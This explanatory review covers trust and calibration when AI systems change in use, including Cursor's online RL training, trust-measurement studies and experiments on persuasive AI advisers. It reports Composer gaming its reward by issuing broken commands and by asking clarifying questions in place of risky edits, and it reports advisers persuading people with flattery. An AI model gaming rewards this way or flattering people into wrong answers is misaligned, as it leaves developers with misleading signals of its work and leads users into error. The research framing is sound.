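# Trust and accountability when AI systems learn alongside people

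## What does it mean for an AI system to learn alongside its users?

Many AI systems stay the same from one release to the next. Others change while people are working with them. A company may retrain them on users' corrections, or they may adjust to a partner's habits or store facts about a person for later use. An adaptive agent is an AI system whose behaviour changes in response to the people it works with. People have to decide how far to trust a system that may behave differently next week. If it causes harm, this also raises a question of accountability, the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

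The code editor Cursor is a well-documented example. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key or ignores. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company turns these choices into training data. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's actions and adjusts the model towards those that score well. In the article's simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A model trained this way should therefore show nothing when it estimates the chance of acceptance at less than a quarter. Cursor's actual scoring is more complicated and takes account of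 other factors, such as the size of the suggestion.

The training method requires frequent changes to the model because it uses data from the version it is currently adjusting. After each adjustment, Cursor has to give users the new version and collect their reactions before adjusting it again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other providers train with fixed datasets or paid labellers and release a named model every few months.

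Suppose a programmer starts using Tab early in such a training run and continues for three weeks. If training ran around the clock, which it may not, she could use as many as 12 to 16 versions a day, or roughly 250 to 340 in all. Cursor reports that the finished model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these changes leave the number of accepted suggestions about the same, so the suggestions that disappeared are mostly ones people would have rejected. By the third week, what she learned in the first week about how carefully to read a suggestion is out of date.

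By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can ship a new version as often as every five hours. They also describe two unintended behaviours. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the scoring. A programmer using Composer at the time might have noticed more questions and fewer edits, and then the reverse, but would have had little chance of guessing why.

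### Four ways a system can change in use

Tab and Composer are examples of retraining on user feedback (corrections, ratings or choices). Retraining changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, for every user at once. At Cursor this takes hours. Users see the effects but not the change itself, because a suggestion doesn't show which version produced it. Each user's influence is also tiny, because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and the model learns from the whole population of programmers.

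A system can instead adapt to one partner during a task by inferring what that person prefers or is trying to do. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), a review of the field, includes a 2021 study in which Li and colleagues set out to develop an agent for the game Team Space Fortress that would identify a human partner's strategy and complement it. Such a system's weights can stay fixed while only its estimate of the partner changes. In other designs, the system also learns how to act during the task. In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) paired people with a virtual robot in a simulated earthquake rescue. The robot could lift large rocks and break them up; the human could lift only small ones but understood better how the pile would fall. During the session, the robot used reinforcement learning to work out which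 of its actions helped the team. This kind of adaptation happens within minutes or hours, and the partner has to infer it from the system's behaviour.

Memory is less well studied. A system that stores information about a user can answer the same request differently next month, even if its weights have not changed. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that memory and personalisation may reshape what an agent retrieves and prioritises. A stored fact can affect answers as soon as the system next retrieves it, but only for that user. Whether she can see the stored fact depends on the product. A list of stored memories would help, but even a full list would not show her which items shaped a particular answer.

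Finally, the provider can replace the version for everyone. These replacements typically come months apart and may change everything about the system at once, though users at least know that something has changed when the release is named. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it announced changes to communication style and to how much effort the model puts into a task, and acknowledged that existing benchmarks capture these poorly. Providers can also change the instructions, safety rules or tools around a model without changing the model itself, and Lou and colleagues note that users are sometimes unaware of this. Users typically have no say in updates, no record of what changed and no way to decline, according to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. One man in the study had spent months building a romantic companion on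 OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said OpenAI had "lobotomized" the companion when it withdrew the model.

These categories overlap. Each Composer checkpoint is trained on user feedback and also replaces the previous one for all users. The distinction still matters for accountability, because users' behaviour helps produce a retrained model, whereas a provider that rewrites a model's instructions makes the change alone.

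A system can also seem to have changed when none of this has happened, because a chatbot's behaviour drifts over a long conversation even though its weights stay the same. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested a display that shows users this drift by reading the model's internal activity. One participant ignored the display and gave the model the highest possible rating for empathy, although its measured empathy was negative on every turn and fell sharply on the sixth.

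### Co-learning, strictly and loosely

Co-learning means that a person and an AI system each change through repeated work together. In the strict sense, both must learn, but much of the literature does not show this.

Kumar and colleagues reviewed 77 studies published before January 2024. Of these, 26 used the term "mutual adaptation", 19 "co-adaptation", 17 "co-learning", 13 "mutual learning" and 9 "co-evolution". These counts add up to more than 77, so some studies must use several terms. Kumar and colleagues classified the great majority as two-way, but in some studies presented as mutual, only one side adapted. One of these used a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden human operates a machine that appears to act by itself. Another was about a prosthetic hand that recognises its wearer's muscle signals.

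The evidence is also thin. Fifteen of the 77 studies had fewer than ten participants, and another 23 reported no participants, in several cases because they were proposals or theoretical papers. The review lists better trust as a reported benefit in 18 studies. Given the sample sizes and mix of designs, that count indicates what has interested researchers but is weak evidence that co-learning raises trust.

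van Zoelen and colleagues propose a tidier vocabulary. In their scheme co-adaptation takes seconds to hours and its results need not last. Co-learning takes hours to weeks, has improvement as an explicit goal, and produces behaviour that persists and may carry over to new contexts. Co-evolution runs for weeks to years and may never settle. By these definitions their own rescue experiment studied co-adaptation, as they acknowledge. The Cursor case looks more like co-evolution, and a lopsided version of it: the programmer adjusts to this particular model, while the model adjusts to programmers in general.

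Any experiment on trust, then, raises the question of whether the system really learned from the participants, followed a script that made it appear to learn, or stayed fixed while only the people changed. An experiment with a scripted system can show how people react to the appearance of learning, but not what happens when their reactions feed back into the system.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

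The usual definition of trust in this field comes from work on autopilots, ships and factory controls. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still opens its chapter on trust with this definition, and calls for research on trust as a process that develops over many interactions.

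Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting an output or handing over a task. Trust affects reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion in Cursor is reliance, so Cursor's training data record what programmers accept and are only indirect evidence of what they trust. A programmer might accept a suggestion she doubts because correcting it is quicker than typing the code herself.

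Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's reliability. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust is the opposite error, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Lee and See call this "distrust", but the National Academies cite evidence that distrust is a separate attitude, closer to active suspicion, so "undertrust" is the safer word.

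Calibration also has a time dimension. Lee and See say that trust has high temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do, and low temporal specificity when it reflects only long-term changes. Trust has high functional specificity when it distinguishes between parts of a system. For example, a programmer might trust Composer to write tests but not to alter a database. Trust in an adaptive agent needs both kinds of specificity, because retraining can improve one function and damage another within hours.

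According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a system on three kinds of information: what it does and has done (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). They cite research on human relationships suggesting that trust based on understanding motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. Retraining can change the process and make the performance record obsolete, while the purpose may well stay the same. If so, knowing what a company rewards its model for could be a better basis for trust than a month of good results, though few users will have that information.

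A second review, *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), covers 127 studies from 101 papers and divides trust into three layers, which *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) explains. Dispositional trust is a person's fairly stable tendency to trust automation in general, which varies with things like age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the difficulty and risk of the task and the person's mood, expertise and attention. Learned trust comes from experience of how the technology performs. People bring some of it to a system and form the rest during use. The part formed during use is most vulnerable when a system changes, because it is based on what the person has seen the system do.

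Experience also shapes a person's mental model, their working idea of what a system does well and where it fails. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that people have to build mental models of machine-learning systems largely by trial and error, because there are no explicit rules to inspect, and that these mental models are often wrong. If the system then changes, people may not notice or may not know how to revise their beliefs about it.

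### Experience with a version that no longer exists

Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's reliability, so a change in either the person or the system can make it miscalibrated. Suppose the programmer believes all week that 70% of suggestions are right, and on Monday she is correct. If retraining raises the figure to 85% by Friday, she now undertrusts the system. If it lowers the figure to 55%, she overtrusts it.

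She cannot easily fix this by paying closer attention. Suppose she sees 40 suggestions from each version and 70% are right. Her estimate for any one version then has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, too wide to tell a 70% version from an 80% one. Pooling several weeks of experience would shrink the margin, but most of that experience would be with versions that Cursor has since replaced. More use would keep improving her estimate if the system were fixed, but because it changes, she has to give up some precision to keep her estimate current, usually without knowing when the changes happened.

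How much this matters depends on the size of the changes. Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint for significant regressions before deploying it, and the gains it reports for Composer 1.5 are modest, with 2.28% more of the agent's edits persisting in the code and users sending 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. If every change were that small and evenly spread, users' experience from last month would still be a decent guide. But averages can hide tasks that got much worse, and the drift towards clarifying questions shows that behaviour can change a lot in ways the developer did not plan before the developer corrects it.

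Research on teams generally assumes that repeated interaction brings partners' expectations into line. Lou and colleagues argue that this may fail when one partner's way of deciding keeps changing, and that continued updating could even widen the gap. Their argument is theoretical, but there is some evidence for the simpler claim that people are slow to react to a decline in performance. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it perform worse.

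People may keep relying on an AI system even when they can see that it has become less reliable. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or look at the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, when people were better off inspecting the image themselves. An indicator on the screen showed the reliability throughout. Participants who were overtrusting the drone and received no extra warning did not change their behaviour. The experimenters had tied the drone's reliability to the weather, so the drone was not learning. These participants could see both the weather and the indicator, but a programmer whose assistant was retrained overnight may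 see neither the cause of a change in reliability nor a measure of it.

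## How can trust be measured and modelled while a system changes?

To tell whether the programmer overtrusts this week's version of her assistant, a researcher needs to measure both her trust and the assistant's reliability in that same week. The researcher can estimate reliability by counting right and wrong suggestions. Trust is harder to measure because it is an attitude, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers ask people about it, or infer it from their behaviour or from physiological signals such as brain activity. All three methods have known weaknesses, and a changing system makes most of those weaknesses worse.

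### What people report and what they do

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. Of the 33 studies in the review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, 24 used self-report alone, seven combined it with another method and two used behaviour alone. Good questionnaires exist, including a 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form that McGrath and others validated in 2025. Both are described in *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people's use of generative AI. Scores on both changed when experimenters made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

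According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, many other questionnaires mix questions about trust as an attitude (Lee and See's sense) with questions about trust as an intention to act. Someone who thinks well of an assistant but may not use it at work would score high on the first kind and low on the second.

The timing of trust measurements matters more when the system changes. If a new version arrives at noon, a single questionnaire at the end of the day blends trust in both versions in unknown proportions. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) also notes that two people can give the same rating at the same moment although their trust has followed different paths. Asking more often helps but interrupts the work. A common compromise is a single slider shown at intervals. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological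 signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) used a slider every 45 seconds and compared it with a 12-item questionnaire after each trial. The two agreed fairly well (an adjusted R² of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

Reliance behaviour is easier to collect, since software can log every suggestion a person accepts, overrides or ignores and every task they delegate. But the same choice can come from different attitudes, and people don't always rely most on the source they trust most. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a think-aloud and interview study, students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because social barriers discouraged them from consulting the experts. The study was about how students judged the two sources, not about a system that learned from them.

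Agreement is also ambiguous. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may accept advice because it matches what she already thought. Some experiments avoid this problem by having people answer first, then showing them the AI's answer and measuring how far they move towards it. That works in a laboratory, but few people would do each task twice at work.

When both the system and the person can change, a rise in the acceptance rate is also hard to interpret, because either could have caused it. Tab's acceptance rate rose with the new model, but a programmer who read every suggestion as carefully as before would have accepted a larger share because more of them were good, even if she trusted Tab no more than she used to.

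What a person does before judging the output is more informative. Rindfuss and colleagues logged how long participants spent checking the system's answers and how many they left unchecked. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, had players of an online search-and-rescue game decide whether to add a robot's findings to the team's map before seeing them, so the choice could depend only on what they expected. The closest equivalent for a programmer is how often she merges code without reading it, though that reflects deadlines as well as trust.

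### Physiological signals

Sensors can record heart rate, sweating, eye movements and brain activity continuously without interrupting anyone, but none of these signals measures trust directly. Heart rate, for instance, reflects stress but not necessarily trust, as Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) note in *CRiDiT*. Researchers therefore also ask people to rate their trust repeatedly, fit a statistical model that predicts the ratings from the signals, and check its predictions against ratings that were not used to fit it.

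Rindfuss and colleagues used six kinds of wearable sensor, more than earlier studies, to measure the heart, breathing, skin, eyes, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. Twelve people monitored a simulated system that classified satellite data as showing troop movements or not. They could check its answers against images and overrule it. Each person worked with a different version of the system on each of four days. The versions were right either 67% or 84% of the time and gave explanations in either terse or natural language. None of the versions learned. The participants gave 2,304 slider ratings over the four days.

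The model predicted held-back ratings with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accounted for about 64% of their variation. That is a respectable result, but it can't be credited to the sensors alone, because the model could also draw on button clicks, personality questionnaires, the day's explanation style and a slider on which people reported how much they had relied on the system. It kept 11 of the 16 behavioural and task measures (69%), compared with 27% to 44% of the features from each sensor. Rindfuss and colleagues have not yet tested how well the model does with fewer sensors.

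Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, used the same task but inferred trust from brain activity alone, recorded through 62 scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG). Ten people rated their trust every 30 seconds. The researchers modelled trust as a hidden state that carries over from one moment to the next. Predictions correlated with ratings at 0.60 on average, against 0.36 for a model that treated each moment separately, and the typical error was 0.12. These figures come from analysis after the event, in which the model could also use brain activity recorded later in the trial, which a live monitor could not do.

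Neither study shows that sensors could follow trust through an update. The held-back trials came from people and system versions already in the training data. When Rindfuss and colleagues held back all of a person's trials instead, accuracy fell. They also told participants that each day's system was new, which users of a continuously retrained product are rarely told. Their model did worst for the people whose trust swung most sharply, with errors of 0.15 and 0.21 for two of them, and a monitor would most need to catch sudden swings after a bad update.

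*An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025) came closer to studying a system that changes. The experimenters switched a simulated robot arm between 90% and 30% accuracy during the session, though the arm did not learn. Ten participants could move a slider at any time to rate their trust. Here too, the EEG models performed worst for participants who changed their ratings often and by large amounts.

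Qin and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that a slider rating is not an objective measure of the underlying attitude. A model trained to reproduce ratings will also reproduce their errors. At best, sensor data can be used to estimate the rating a person would have given if asked, which could be useful for a flight controller who has no time to answer questions. For a programmer at her desk, answering an occasional question is easier than wearing a cap of electrodes.

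None of this measures calibration, which also requires an up-to-date estimate of the system's reliability. Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that tracks both the user's trust and its own trustworthiness. It estimates trust from acceptances and ratings, with acceptances carrying about 85% of the weight, and subtracts its estimate of trustworthiness. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the system warns the user or prompts the chatbot to respond differently. They logged 144 steps over 15 sessions on hiring, finance and legal tasks, without retraining the chatbot. The trustworthiness estimate was the weak part. It started from a general benchmark score rather than evidence about the task, then changed according to an observer's judgements of each event. Such an estimate could be badly out of date after retraining, and the system would then report its own error as a gap in the user's trust.

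### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang try to predict trust mainly from the system's record of successes and failures. They treat a person's trust after each task as a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, alpha and beta. Alpha stands for accumulated good experience and beta for bad. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

trust = alpha / (alpha + beta)

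Each success adds a fixed weight to alpha, and each failure adds a fixed weight to beta. The larger the sum of alpha and beta, the narrower the curve and the less one more event can move it. If both weights are 1, someone who starts at Beta(1, 1) has trust of 0.5, and a failure on the first task lowers it to 0.33, a fall of 17 percentage points. If she has instead reached Beta(33, 9), her trust is 0.79, and one failure lowers it to 0.77. The model therefore reproduces the established finding that trust becomes more stable as people gain experience with the same system.

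Earlier experiments also found that failures usually affect trust more than successes do. Part of this difference appears even when successes and failures have equal weight. At Beta(33, 9), a success raises trust by half a percentage point, while a failure lowers it by nearly two, because the person already expected success. Unequal weights add to the effect. If each failure counts two and a half times as much as each success, a ratio Guo and Yang use in an illustration, the same failure lowers trust from 0.79 to 33/44.5, or 0.74.

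The weights also determine where trust ends up. If the system's reliability stays at r, trust converges on

r × (success weight) / [r × (success weight) + (1 − r) × (failure weight)]

If successes and failures count equally, trust settles at the system's success rate, r, so the person ends up calibrated. If failures count two and a half times as much, trust settles at 0.78 for a system that is right 90% of the time and at 0.48 for one that is right 70% of the time. On this account, more experience would never correct the undertrust. The comparison assumes that a trust of 0.78 means the same as an expected success rate of 78%, which is questionable because people in the experiment behind the model rated trust and perceived reliability separately.

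In that experiment, 39 people flew four simulated drones while checking the drones' threat alerts over 100 trials, and rated their trust after each one. The experimenters set the drones' reliability at 70%, 80% or 90%, and the drones did not learn. Guo and Yang fitted the starting values and weights to each person, using their first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and what was typical of the other 38 people. For most participants, failures had a larger weight than successes. The model's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models, which Guo and Yang adapted to use only the drones' performance.

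This is lower than the errors in the sensor studies, though the tasks differ and the regular ratings helped. When the model received a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. The model also fitted some people badly. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", who reported low trust throughout. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) again found three types among 130 people working with an automated threat detector. An AI system could also use the same kind of count to estimate how far it can rely on a human partner, an estimate known as artificial trust.

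Guo and Yang list the assumption of constant ability first among their model's limitations. If a system's ability changes, a person who updates her trust as the model describes can end up trusting it too much or too little. Suppose two systems each complete 40 trials, with an update halfway through. System A gets 14 of the first 20 right and 18 of the next 20, while System B gets 18 and then 14. A person who starts at Beta(1, 1) with equal weights adds 32 successes and 8 failures in either case and ends at Beta(33, 9), so her trust in each system is 33/42, or about 0.79. But if the last 20 trials reflect what the systems can now do, A is 90% reliable and B is 70% reliable. She undertrusts A by about 11 points and overtrusts B by about 9.

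Giving failures more weight does not distinguish the two systems. If each failure counts two and a half times as much as a success, her trust in both drops to 33/54, or 0.61. She no longer overtrusts B, but she undertrusts A by 29 points. Extra caution about failures protects people when a system gets worse but makes them undertrust one that improves, because the count does not record when the failures happened.

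### Forgetting old evidence

The standard remedy comes from research on online marketplaces. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed rating traders with the same Beta distribution. They noted that old feedback may mislead because a trader can change, so they multiplied past evidence by a forgetting factor each time new feedback arrived. The factor ranges from 0, which keeps only the latest feedback, to 1, which keeps all feedback at full weight.

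Suppose the person multiplies both alpha and beta by 0.9 before adding each new result. An event ten trials ago then counts for about a third of its original weight, and one 20 trials ago for about an eighth. The expected estimates separate, and both end up close to the systems' current reliability:

| | First 20 trials | Last 20 trials | Trust, counting everything equally | Expected trust, with forgetting |
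|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 14 right | 18 right | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| System B | 18 right | 14 right | 0.79 | 0.72 |

In this version, the starting values of 1 and 1 fade along with everything else. Jøsang and Ismail keep them at full strength, which pulls the estimates towards 0.5 and gives about 0.81 and 0.68.

Forgetting older trials makes the estimate noisier. The figures in the table are averages over the possible orders of successes and failures. With two failures in the last 20 trials, trust in A would end at about 0.94 if the failures came first and about 0.77 if they came last. For a system that stays 70% reliable, an estimate with this much forgetting keeps varying by about 10 percentage points (one standard deviation) however long the person uses it. Counting all trials equally reduces that to about 7 points after 40 trials and 2 after 400.

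*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) reports that with a decay factor of 0.9, a model can never be more certain than the same model without decay is after about eight observations. A lower factor means faster forgetting, which makes the estimates fluctuate a lot. In the paper's example, a system succeeds five times and then fails once. The estimated chance of success is then 0.75 without decay, but about 0.5 with a factor of 0.5.

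The right factor depends on how quickly the system changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite a rule of thumb, 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which behaviour stays stable. The factor should be about 0.95 for an assistant that changes every 20 suggestions and 0.995 for one that changes every 200. They also note that the literature contained no method for estimating m. A programmer who does not know when updates happen also has little basis for estimating it.

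A hidden Markov model is a more elaborate alternative to forgetting old results. It treats a system as moving between several unseen states, each with its own success rate, and infers from the results which state the system is probably in. This would suit a service that alternates between a normal mode and an overloaded one. It fits a retrained model less well, since each new version may behave unlike any earlier one.

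All of this describes how a careful estimator could behave, but experiments are needed to show how people actually revise their beliefs. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) sets out rival rules they might follow, in which people underweight evidence, discount results that contradict their beliefs, or give more weight to recent results.

### What the count leaves out

The model works only if every task ends in a clear success or failure that the person sees straight away, and much work with AI does not. A bug in accepted code may surface weeks later, after Cursor has replaced the version that wrote it. Each of Composer's clarifying questions could have counted as a success, a failure or neither. The count also gives a mislabelled variable and a deleted database equal weight, and it produces a single figure for a system that may have improved at one task and got worse at another.

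People use more than track records when deciding whether to accept an AI's recommendation. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) surveys research on these decisions and identifies seven kinds of information, including past performance. Others include similar earlier cases, the system's stated confidence, the reasons behind a recommendation, and how much the input would have to differ to change it. A good explanation can justify trusting an answer from a version with no record. Other people's experience also matters. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model so that a person's trust in a robot also responds to a teammate's reported trust in it, assuming teammates report honestly.

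A system's messages about itself can affect trust more than its record does, at least briefly. Perkins and colleagues ran a game in which one robot was scripted to earn points in every round and another to lose them. After the third round, the successful robot began warning that it would not identify targets accurately, and the number of players who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. The failing robot apologised and promised to do better, and the number who accepted its findings rose from 10 to 18. Someone predicting trust from successes and failures alone would have expected the opposite in both cases. These results are preliminary and come from small groups without statistical tests, and players started to disregard the messages after about two rounds.

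The count also leaves out motives. A programmer who read that Composer had learned to issue broken commands to avoid a penalty might reasonably trust it less, even if it had never done so for her. In Lee and See's terms, she would have learned something about process and purpose, while the count measures only performance.

The model also doesn't account for news of an update, but this is easy to add. Suppose the person hears about the update after the first 20 trials and cuts both alpha and beta to a tenth of their values. Her trust stays the same but now rests on very little evidence. For system A, Beta(15, 7) becomes Beta(1.5, 0.7), and 18 successes in the next 20 trials bring her trust to 19.5/22.2, or 0.88. For system B, the same steps give 15.9/22.2, or 0.72. These match the expected results of constant forgetting, but the order of the failures no longer matters and her estimate keeps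 getting more precise as she uses the new version. However, she has to know when the update happened and roughly how much it changed the system. If the update was minor, she has discarded evidence that was still good.

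## Do people adjust their trust correctly through repeated use?

The Beta model assumes that people see every result, but real users often don't find out whether an answer was right, and when they do, they may not change their minds. Recent experiments suggest that the lack of feedback is the bigger problem. People who promptly learn the right answer usually come to rely less on a bad system, though often too slowly. People who never learn it may keep following a system that is wrong every time.

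### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses and analysis plans beforehand. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the last.

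The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, that answer was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers. The models did not learn. They could refer to earlier conversations, but the researchers fixed how often they were right, so only the participants could adjust.

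Some participants received the correct answer as feedback after each conversation, and others received no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer in the last conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
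| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The model's record made a large difference when people received feedback and no detectable difference when they didn't. The never-right adviser's apparent advantage without feedback in Experiment 3 could easily be chance. Experiment 3 is the stronger test because it randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

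The percentages in Experiment 3 are lower because its final question was different. The first two experiments ended with a question the participant was unsure about. Experiment 3 ended with the one the participant was most confidently right about, so the adviser had to talk people out of a correct answer held with 95% confidence on average. Jones and colleagues estimate that someone with confidence c would switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2, which comes to about 40% in Experiment 1 and 3% in Experiment 3. The never-right adviser still persuaded unsure people more often than chance, even after they had seen it fail four times in a row. With confident people who had received feedback, its 21% success rate was not significantly above chance.

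People without feedback noticed some of the adviser's errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. But they did not come to distrust the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

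Participants' ratings also didn't match their behaviour. Those who received feedback in Experiment 1 rated the never-right adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% followed it in the last conversation. A questionnaire alone would have made their trust look better calibrated than it was in practice. They also couldn't tell whether the adviser was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them, and rated the two explanations about equally likely.

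Earlier studies found that people could sometimes judge human advisers without feedback. One possible clue is how often the adviser agrees with them. Suppose a person is right with probability p and an adviser with probability a, and their errors are independent. On questions with two answers, they will agree with probability

pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% reliable adviser on 74% of questions and with a 50% reliable one on 50%, which is a noticeable difference. But someone who is right only half the time will agree with any adviser on 50% of questions, however reliable it is. Jones and colleagues deliberately put participants in this position by choosing questions so that each person had got half of them wrong and the adviser disagreed on half. An experienced programmer might therefore spot a bad assistant without outside feedback, while a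 beginner could not. The experiments are closer to the beginner's situation, which is when people most need advice.

### Human advisers and flattery

The human advisers in Experiment 4 were other participants, who argued for whichever answer the researchers gave them. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In the last conversation, a perfect record raised agreement with GPT-5 by 35 percentage points. It raised agreement with the human advisers by 6 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

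The human advisers were lay people, not experts, and in about half the conversations they were arguing against their own first answer. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Weak explanations may therefore have cancelled out the benefit of a good record. Jones and colleagues also suggest that people may see software as more consistent than humans, and so treat its past as a better guide to its future. That assumption would be risky if the provider retrains the product every few hours.

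People seemed willing to rely on GPT-5 before it had built a good record. In the first conversation, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which is not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. The evidence for the loss is good, but the evidence against a gain is weaker. GPT-5 had argued for the right answer in most of those first conversations but in only half of the last ones. A fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, showed a rise from 74% to 90%.

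To find out what made the models persuasive, the researchers also used GPT-5.5 to label 3,563 conversations for features such as mathematical arguments, appeals to authority and flattery. When a model disagreed with a participant, flattery in its opening message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of persuading them, after adjusting for what the participant had written first. For example, a model that would otherwise persuade 70% of people would persuade 85% at those odds. No other feature of the opening message predicted success. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

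People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who described themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not. Participants earned no money for correct answers, and people with more at stake might take more care.

### How well people learn from feedback

Four conversations give people little evidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each, with immediate feedback. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw a simulated AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They had to judge whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to whether it was right.

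The simulated AI did not learn and was right half the time throughout. For one group its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. For others its confidence was too high, too low or reversed (high when the AI was usually wrong). Between the first ten trials and the last ten, the share of correct judgements rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. With reversed confidence it rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of that group did not learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

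Li and Steyvers model this learning with two quantities. One is baseline trust, b, and the other is the weight a person gives to the AI's confidence, w. If the AI reports confidence c, the person's estimate v of the chance that it is right follows from

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

After each trial, the person compares v with the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts b and w in proportion to the error. On average, participants started with b at about 0.6 and w at about 0.69, so they expected an AI that reported 90% confidence to be right 89% of the time. At the average learning rates in the overconfident group, one confident mistake by the AI would lower that estimate to 82%.

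The learning rates in this model don't shrink with experience the way they do in the Beta model. Recent results therefore count for more than old ones, and someone who learned this way could keep up with a changing system as long as they kept getting feedback. Li and Steyvers did not test this possibility. They expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

People who failed to learn the reversed pattern had much lower learning rates than those who succeeded. After an AI error, the successful learners adjusted the weight they gave to the AI's confidence about 30 times as fast.

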